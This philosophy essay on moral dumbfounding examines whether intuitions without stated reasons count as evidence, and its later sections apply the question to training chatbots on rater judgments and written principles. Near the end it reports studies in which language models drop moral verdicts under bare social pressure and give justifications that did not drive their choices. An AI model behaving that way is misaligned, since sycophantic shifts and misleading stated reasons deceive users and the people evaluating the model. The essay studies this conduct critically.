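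The philosopher Peter Railton offers a defence that fits better with psychology. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, describes the affective system, which produces feelings, as a flexible learning system rather than a set of fixed responses that evolution installed. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) explains how such learning could work. The brain keeps predicting what will happen and corrects itself when it is wrong, gradually building a model of the physical and social world. Even rats do more than repeat habits, since after a rat has explored a maze, its brain activity at rest can trace shortcuts it has never taken. Railton thinks that people simulate social situations in a similar way, including how events would feel to others. Someone's unease about Julie and Mark could therefore draw on what they have learned about sex, secrets and families, and could reflect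 a risk they have sensed but can't put into words.

This would explain why so many of Royzman's participants did not believe that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed, since one sentence in a story is unlikely to undo a lifetime of learning. The feeling may be good evidence that the siblings took a real risk, for which people can fairly blame them even if all went well. But if the story also made clear that there was never any risk, a feeling that tracks risk would be a false alarm. Railton's defence therefore supports the verdict by supplying a harm-based reason for it, which does not show that harmless incest is wrong.

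It is also unclear how well anyone could have learned what to feel about this case, because learning requires feedback and few people know how things turned out for adult siblings who slept together. Greene (2017) replies to Railton that some intuitions that feel like moral duty may only reflect the limits of affective learning. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* adds that even if a sophisticated learning system produces our intuitions, philosophers who appeal to them still have to give reasons for trusting them.

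### Where justification stops

People who approve of what Julie and Mark did usually say that it hurt nobody. If asked why hurting people matters, they may answer that pain is bad, and if asked why that is, most will have nothing to add. Any chain of reasons must stop somewhere, go round in a circle or continue forever. Hume made this point about ethics, and Railton notes that Hume also made it about logic, saying that people could not reason at all unless they trusted some of their mental habits without an argument.

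Haidt ran into the same problem in *Jonathan Haidt*, his interview with Sommers. One of his examples of a moral truth was that people should take care of those over whom they have authority. When Sommers asked what made that true, Haidt repeated the question several times and said, "now I feel like I'm the subject of one of my own dumbfounding experiments". He then answered that nothing makes it true, and that it grows out of who we are.

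Crisp points out that philosophers who use debunking arguments must also eventually rest their premises on something they accept without inferring it from anything else. Singer accepts that he needs such a starting point, and suggests that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one is a rational intuition. He argues that evolution did not produce this intuition, because natural selection gives people little concern for strangers.

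The regress is a good reason to reject the premise that every warranted judgment needs a stated reason, because if the premise were true, nobody would have any warranted moral judgments. But some stopping points are better than others. Almost everyone accepts that hurting people is wrong, and that principle explains a huge number of other judgments. The claim that incest is wrong even when it harms nobody explains very few, and many people reject it. Someone who stops at the incest claim therefore has less support than someone who stops at harm, even though neither can give a further reason.

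The philosopher Jesse Prinz also holds that basic values provide reasons without resting on further reasons, and he takes moral dumbfounding as evidence for this. *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant*, a companion to the lecture *Moral Dumbfounding*, objects that he ignores the experiment's comparison between stories. Prinz could still be right about basic values, because the regress of reasons supports his view regardless of what happened in the interviews.

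Haidt thinks moral truths resemble truths about beauty or comedy. Some comedians really are funnier than others, but only because of the kind of creatures we are. He doesn't think there are moral facts that would bind rational creatures on any planet. If moral truths are like this, people's intuitive responses are the most important evidence about them. The objection that evolution didn't shape our intuitions to track independent moral facts then has much less force, because there are no such facts to track.

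A drawback of this defence is that if people's responses settle what is wrong, different responses would have made different things wrong. Sommers asked whether a father in 1930s Alabama, where repugnance toward homosexuality was much stronger than in 2005, would have been right to tell his son not to marry a man. Haidt agreed that this was a fair reading of his theory. The theory also does not clearly condemn Julie and Mark. When Sommers asked for his own verdict, Haidt said, "It's fine with me", because he is a liberal and the act harmed nobody.

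### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium, which gives intuitions some weight without simply trusting them. A person using it adjusts general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. If an attractive principle conflicts with a judgment, the person may have to revise either one.

Rawls admits only "considered judgments" to this process. He leaves out judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from them. The person judging should also have the ability, opportunity and desire to reach the right answer.

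Being unable to give a reason does not disqualify a judgment. In a 1951 paper that anticipated the method, Rawls even required that people not reach their judgments by consciously applying a principle. The requirement makes sense, because a judgment that someone has derived from a principle can't serve as an independent test of it. (The same paper ruled out hypothetical cases, which would have excluded Julie and Mark at once.)

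Some dumbfounded verdicts can therefore pass the 1971 filter, but not all do. The people Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded" were calm and had nothing to gain, so their verdicts seem to qualify. People who are overwhelmed by disgust, or who have lost confidence after ten minutes of counterarguments, should wait and see whether they reach the same verdict again. The filter also requires people to judge the case as described. If they are instead judging a story in which the relationship breaks down, their verdict may be sound, but it is about a different case.

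Passing the filter gives a verdict some weight, and Bayes' rule shows what the weight depends on. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that before consulting their intuition, someone thinks it equally likely that an act is wrong or not wrong, a prior probability of 0.5. If the act is wrong, there is a 0.9 chance that they will have the intuition that it is. The false-alarm rate is the chance that they will have the same intuition if the act is not wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3, the probability that the act is wrong, given the intuition, is

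(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75.

If the false-alarm rate is 0.8, the result is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

The intuition is useful evidence in the first case and nearly worthless in the second. If the false-alarm rate were also 0.9, the probability would stay at 0.5. So a successful debunking argument removes the support the intuition gave, but it does not show that the act is permissible.

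The same reasoning explains why widespread agreement may count for little. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3, two people who have the intuition independently raise the probability to 0.9. If both have it only because they inherited the same aversion, the probability stays at 0.75, the same as with one person.

Nobody can measure how accurate moral intuitions are, because that would require a list of wrong acts that did not itself depend on intuitions. People often condemn the acts in harmless-taboo stories, but counting those judgments as errors assumes that harmless acts aren't wrong, which is the point in dispute.

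Applied to Julie and Mark, reflective equilibrium starts from three claims that can't all be true:

- What Julie and Mark did was wrong.
- An act is wrong only if it harms someone or risks harming them.
- Julie and Mark neither harmed anyone nor risked doing so.

Anyone who accepts that Julie and Mark's act was harmless has to give up either the verdict that it was wrong or the harm principle. It is possible to keep both by doubting that the act was harmless, as many of Royzman's participants in effect did.

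A person who drops the verdict arrives at Haidt's position. To be consistent, they should also stop condemning Jennifer, if they accept that she hurt nobody, and should explain why both stories provoke such a strong reaction. Singer's evolutionary account is one explanation. After that, their other beliefs need not give them a reason to bring the verdict back.

A person who keeps the verdict has to reject the principle that only harm makes an act wrong, and find another principle that covers the case. "Incest is wrong" only repeats the verdict. A better candidate might be that brothers and sisters owe each other a relationship without sex. That principle would also apply to adopted siblings who grew up together, but perhaps not to biological siblings who first met as adults. If those results seem right, the principle gains support from cases it was not designed for. If the siblings who met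 as adults seem just as guilty, the principle must be about biological kinship, and the person has to explain why kinship matters when no child can result. They also have to explain why their principle does not bring back older prohibitions. Haidt told Sommers that it would be "very reasonable" to ban gay marriage in a country whose moral life was organized around purity and hierarchy, which many people who condemn Julie and Mark would not want to accept.

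Both positions can be stable, and the method does not settle which is right. Where people end up depends largely on whether they began with more confidence in the verdict or in the harm principle. Singer sees this reliance on starting judgments as a basic fault. A scientific theory has to explain observations, he argues, but a moral theory is about what we ought to do and could be right even if it contradicted every intuition we have. The philosopher Norman Daniels defends a "wide" version of the method, which also includes arguments about where intuitions come from. Singer doesn't object to that version but thinks it is close to empty, because people can revise so much that the judgments no longer constrain the theory. That criticism goes too far, because although the wide version may not settle the disagreement, it does show what else a person must accept to keep the verdict or drop it.

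People may also use the method to justify what they already believe. Haidt compares moral reasoning to a press secretary, who defends a policy without asking why the president adopted it. Searching for a principle that condemns Julie and Mark can look very similar. But a reason can be good even if someone thinks of it after reaching a verdict. Mathematicians often guess a result before they prove it, and that doesn't weaken the proof. The search for reasons must be able to overturn the verdict, though. Someone who invents a new principle each time the last one fails, and never considers giving up the verdict, is rationalizing.

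It is unclear how often people do better than this. Lacewing, in *Expert moral intuition and its development*, describes considerable evidence that people mainly look for support for their own views, and that greater intelligence does not correct this. He also cites studies in which people corrected their automatic reactions when they wanted to be accurate or expected to have to account for their judgments. Haidt's own change of mind is a small example. When Sommers asked whether his theory gave him reason to distrust his anger at President George W. Bush, Haidt said no, because there was no objective truth of the matter and outrage was fun. A few months later, according to a footnote in *Jonathan Haidt*, he agreed that he should question his anger, and that his answer had been an after-the-fact justification of it.

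## Specifying human values for AI when people cannot state their reasons

Companies that build chatbots have to decide how to make them handle moral questions. They write down principles and train the underlying AI models on people's judgments of possible answers. Both methods have a problem when someone condemns an act but can't say why.

### Written principles and learned judgments

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its principles in the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganized them around five values for its models: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

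Anthropic calls its document of guiding principles for the chatbot Claude a constitution. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the January 2026 version is meant to teach Claude how to think as well as what to do. In that version, Anthropic asks Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is close to reflective equilibrium.

Training on people's judgments usually starts with raters, who compare several answers to the same question. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard version, each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

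1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is ln 4, or about 1.39, whether those raters had excellent reasons, poor ones or none.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Julie and Mark did anything wrong. The chatbot says no, because both agreed and nobody was hurt. A rater marks this answer unacceptable. When the developer asks why, the rater says she can't explain it.

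None of OpenAI's five values clearly supports her. Harm minimization favors the chatbot's answer, at least if the story is true. Care might support her a little, since it includes following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But a norm about how to discuss incest tactfully doesn't make incest wrong. A developer could write "incest is wrong even when it harms nobody" into the principles, but that rule would be unsupported and wouldn't help a model decide what to say about Jennifer and the cadaver.

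The two methods also overlap. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, so the written principles partly replace raters.

### What the rater's verdict could mean

A developer's response to this rater should depend on why she has no reason to give. If Haidt is right and reasons did not produce her verdict, further questions will not uncover any. Principles based on people's stated reasons will omit the verdict, while a model trained on her ratings will learn it, but neither method checks whether she is right. Raters who felt repugnance toward gay couples would likewise teach a model to condemn those couples, and hiring more raters with the same feeling would only make the model condemn them more consistently. Leaving out every unexplained verdict is also risky, because some may be correct. When developers can't tell whether a verdict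 is correct, they can have the chatbot describe the disagreement instead of taking a side.

If she has reasons but hasn't voiced them, as Jacobson and Royzman would suspect, better questions may draw them out. "Do you believe their relationship will be fine?" may be easier to answer than "Why is this answer unacceptable?" because she only has to say what she thinks will happen, not build an argument. If she says no, the chatbot's mistake was to treat the act as safe, and the developer can correct that without adding a rule about incest.

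A rater may also object to an answer because it takes a side, even if she has no view about the act. In data that OpenAI released, one participant rejected two answers about whether people should stop eating beef because they imposed an opinion. Such a rater would reject any verdict on Julie and Mark, including a condemnation. Her rating alone doesn't show whether she objects to the act or to the answer, so a model that learns from it to condemn incest may have learned a view she doesn't hold.

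The third possibility is that she follows a principle she can't access. The developer then has to infer it from her verdicts on many cases, changing one detail at a time, as Hauser and colleagues did with Ned and Oscar. She could rate answers about siblings by adoption, siblings who first met as adults, and cousins. A rule that predicted her ratings of new cases would be a good candidate for her principle.

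Ordinary training can teach a model to match people's verdicts without anyone writing down the rule behind them, but the model may have learned a different rule. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models moral dilemmas and then altered the circumstances, for instance by making the hostages the decision-maker's own family. They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. People's verdicts shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close to the decision-maker, while most models' verdicts shifted most when the text spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule.

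GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, but its changes in verdict correlated only moderately with theirs (0.28 to 0.50, depending on how the dilemma was changed). A small open model agreed with people on 35% of the originals, yet followed their changes in verdict more closely when the change to the dilemma was emotional (0.61). These correlations are rough because they come from only 20 dilemmas, but they are still a good reason to test changes in verdicts, since we can learn little about why a model agrees with people from its agreement on the original cases.

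### Asking people without leading them

In Royzman's interviews, participants withdrew their reasons under pressure but still believed that the siblings would come to harm. A chatbot that interviews people about their values could easily mistake a withdrawn reason for an abandoned belief, especially if it argues well. Such a system should record beliefs and stated reasons separately, and collect both before it presents any counterargument. The record for this rater might show that she finds the answer unacceptable, expects the relationship to suffer, and gives no reason. If the system kept only what she said after an argument, the record might wrongly suggest that her only objection was a feeling.

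OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a large attempt to collect people's values along with their reasons. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts, chosen because people might disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. They also scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote their own. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

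People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into changes to the Spec. In one, a model proposed rules and tested whether they improved agreement with participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher proposed the rules, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the importance participants would place on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could read far fewer responses.

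OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it read the Spec, so the 80% figure does not purely measure agreement with the written document. Unexplained judgments can therefore influence a model even when its only instruction is to apply written principles. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

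A dumbfounded rater who is asked to explain every ranking has to write something, and a reason she invents for the form looks the same as one that produced her judgment. A developer could test her criteria by using them to predict how she ranks new answers. If the predictions fail, the criteria are probably incomplete or did not produce her rankings. OpenAI has released CoVal, a dataset of prompts and crowd-written criteria, to help identify which values drive people's preferences.

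### What people would want if they knew more

In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed acting on what people would want if they had learned and thought more. He was writing about a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world, and he argued that its developers should not simply build in their own values. He gave the example of someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense, this person wants box B.

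Yudkowsky extends the idea to humanity. The AI would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed, and he wanted it to be readier to hold back because of an objection than to act on a shared wish.

The rater's verdict arguably should not survive this process. With more knowledge, she would learn whether the siblings were harmed and what caused her reaction. If her aversion comes from the danger of inbreeding, she would see that contraception removes the danger. Even a short interview changes some minds, as it did in Limerick. A verdict unconnected to her other beliefs is also easy to give up.

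Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, depends on what a person would want, whether or not she can defend it. Most people in the dumbfounding interviews kept their verdict after hearing every counterargument. With more time, someone who condemns incest without being able to say why might discover the principle she had been following. She might also want to remain someone who recoils from incest, and the proposal takes account of the kind of people we wish to be. Removing every value that has no further reason behind it would also remove the concern for suffering.

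The rater's verdict therefore shouldn't be removed just because it lacks a stated reason, though it should be if it rests on a factual mistake. Even if the verdict stays, the AI might not act on it, because people who see nothing wrong with the siblings' act might not change their minds after learning more. The order in which the rater learned new facts might also decide whether she kept her verdict, if people can reach different stable positions depending on where they start.

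Nobody can watch this process happen, so an AI would have to predict its outcome. OpenAI asks its models to consider how a user might respond to overlooked information and to help the user reflect, in a passage of the October 2026 Model Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The models should not treat a prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. By that standard, a chatbot could tell the rater about the contraception or ask about the siblings' relationship, but it should not change her verdict for her.

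### When the model gives the reasons

Models can usually produce a moral justification on demand, so it is harder to find out whether the justification influenced their choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses to six dilemmas from 13 models. They had another model sort the justifications into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with roughly 20% of people's.

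Most models' choices broadly matched their reasons, but some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that better fitted stages 3 and 4, which rest on social expectations and rules. The gap was largest in three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally comes before it. The mismatch is suggestive, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a choice may not have a stage of its own. For example, someone can refuse to steal a drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for other patients' rights.

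Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are more optimistic. Earlier researchers had asked philosophers to list the points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, then scored models' answers against these rubrics. Zhu and Lazar had the models write rubrics too. On 100 cases, the rubrics of three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics, while the same models' ordinary answers scored only 68 to 72. Models can evidently list many considerations that they leave out of their ordinary answers.

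But four much smaller models captured 81.2% to 86.2%, so the task barely separates strong models from weak ones. Longer lists are also more likely to include any given point. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish knowing the considerations from organizing them into a sound answer. Their results are compatible with those of Kasat and colleagues, because a model can list the right reasons and still choose on some other basis.

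A model can justify a verdict with a reason that did not drive it. This differs from moral dumbfounding, where listeners can tell that the person has no reason to offer. It is closer to the case of Pat, who endorsed a reason for not swimming after already deciding not to go. A developer can test whether the stated reason affected the verdict by changing the fact it relies on. If a model cites a health risk when condemning an act, and condemns the act just as strongly once the risk is gone, the risk probably did not drive the verdict.

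Researchers have also given models some of Haidt's stories. In *The moral reasoning of LLMs*, Bonnay and Enguehard (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate the wrongness of acts in seven stories from 0 to 100 and justify each rating. The stories included the cut-up flag, the family dog and one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. GPT-4 was harsher than people, but its ratings correlated strongly with theirs. It gave the chicken story 95, citing disrespect, social taboos and a risk of food poisoning. When the researchers objected that the man harmed nobody, it lowered the rating to 89 and mentioned food poisoning again. GPT-4 still gave a reason when a person might have run out of them, but it faced only one objection, not a full devil's-advocate interview.

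Bonnay and Enguehard found that GPT-4's ratings always moved in the direction of the argument, and took this as a sign that it was open to reasons. It could also have been deferring to the person arguing. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or a majority favored a certain answer, without saying why. On moral questions, the models abandoned 37% of their correct answers when pushed away from them, and corrected 37% of their wrong answers when pushed toward the correct ones. "Correct" means little here, because before being pushed the models had matched the test's official answers only about half the time, no better than guessing. But the results still show that these models change moral verdicts without hearing any argument.

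*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports a newer test on GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. Their judgments of harmless taboo violations resembled people's but were slightly more lenient. The models' ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted how wrong they rated it, but perceived harm did not. Haidt found the same pattern in people in 1993. The models presumably learned it from human writing and ratings, as one would expect if training passes on judgments whose reasons nobody stated.

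In a second experiment, GPT-5 consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped when a user asked it to arrange them. It always refused in a comparison case where the user openly meant harm. The study treats this as a failure to act on moral judgments. It may instead be tolerance, since many people would disapprove of a neighbor eating a dead pet but not try to stop it. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know whether GPT-5 treats a taboo as a reason to interfere with someone else's choice, which they can't learn from its verdict on the act alone.
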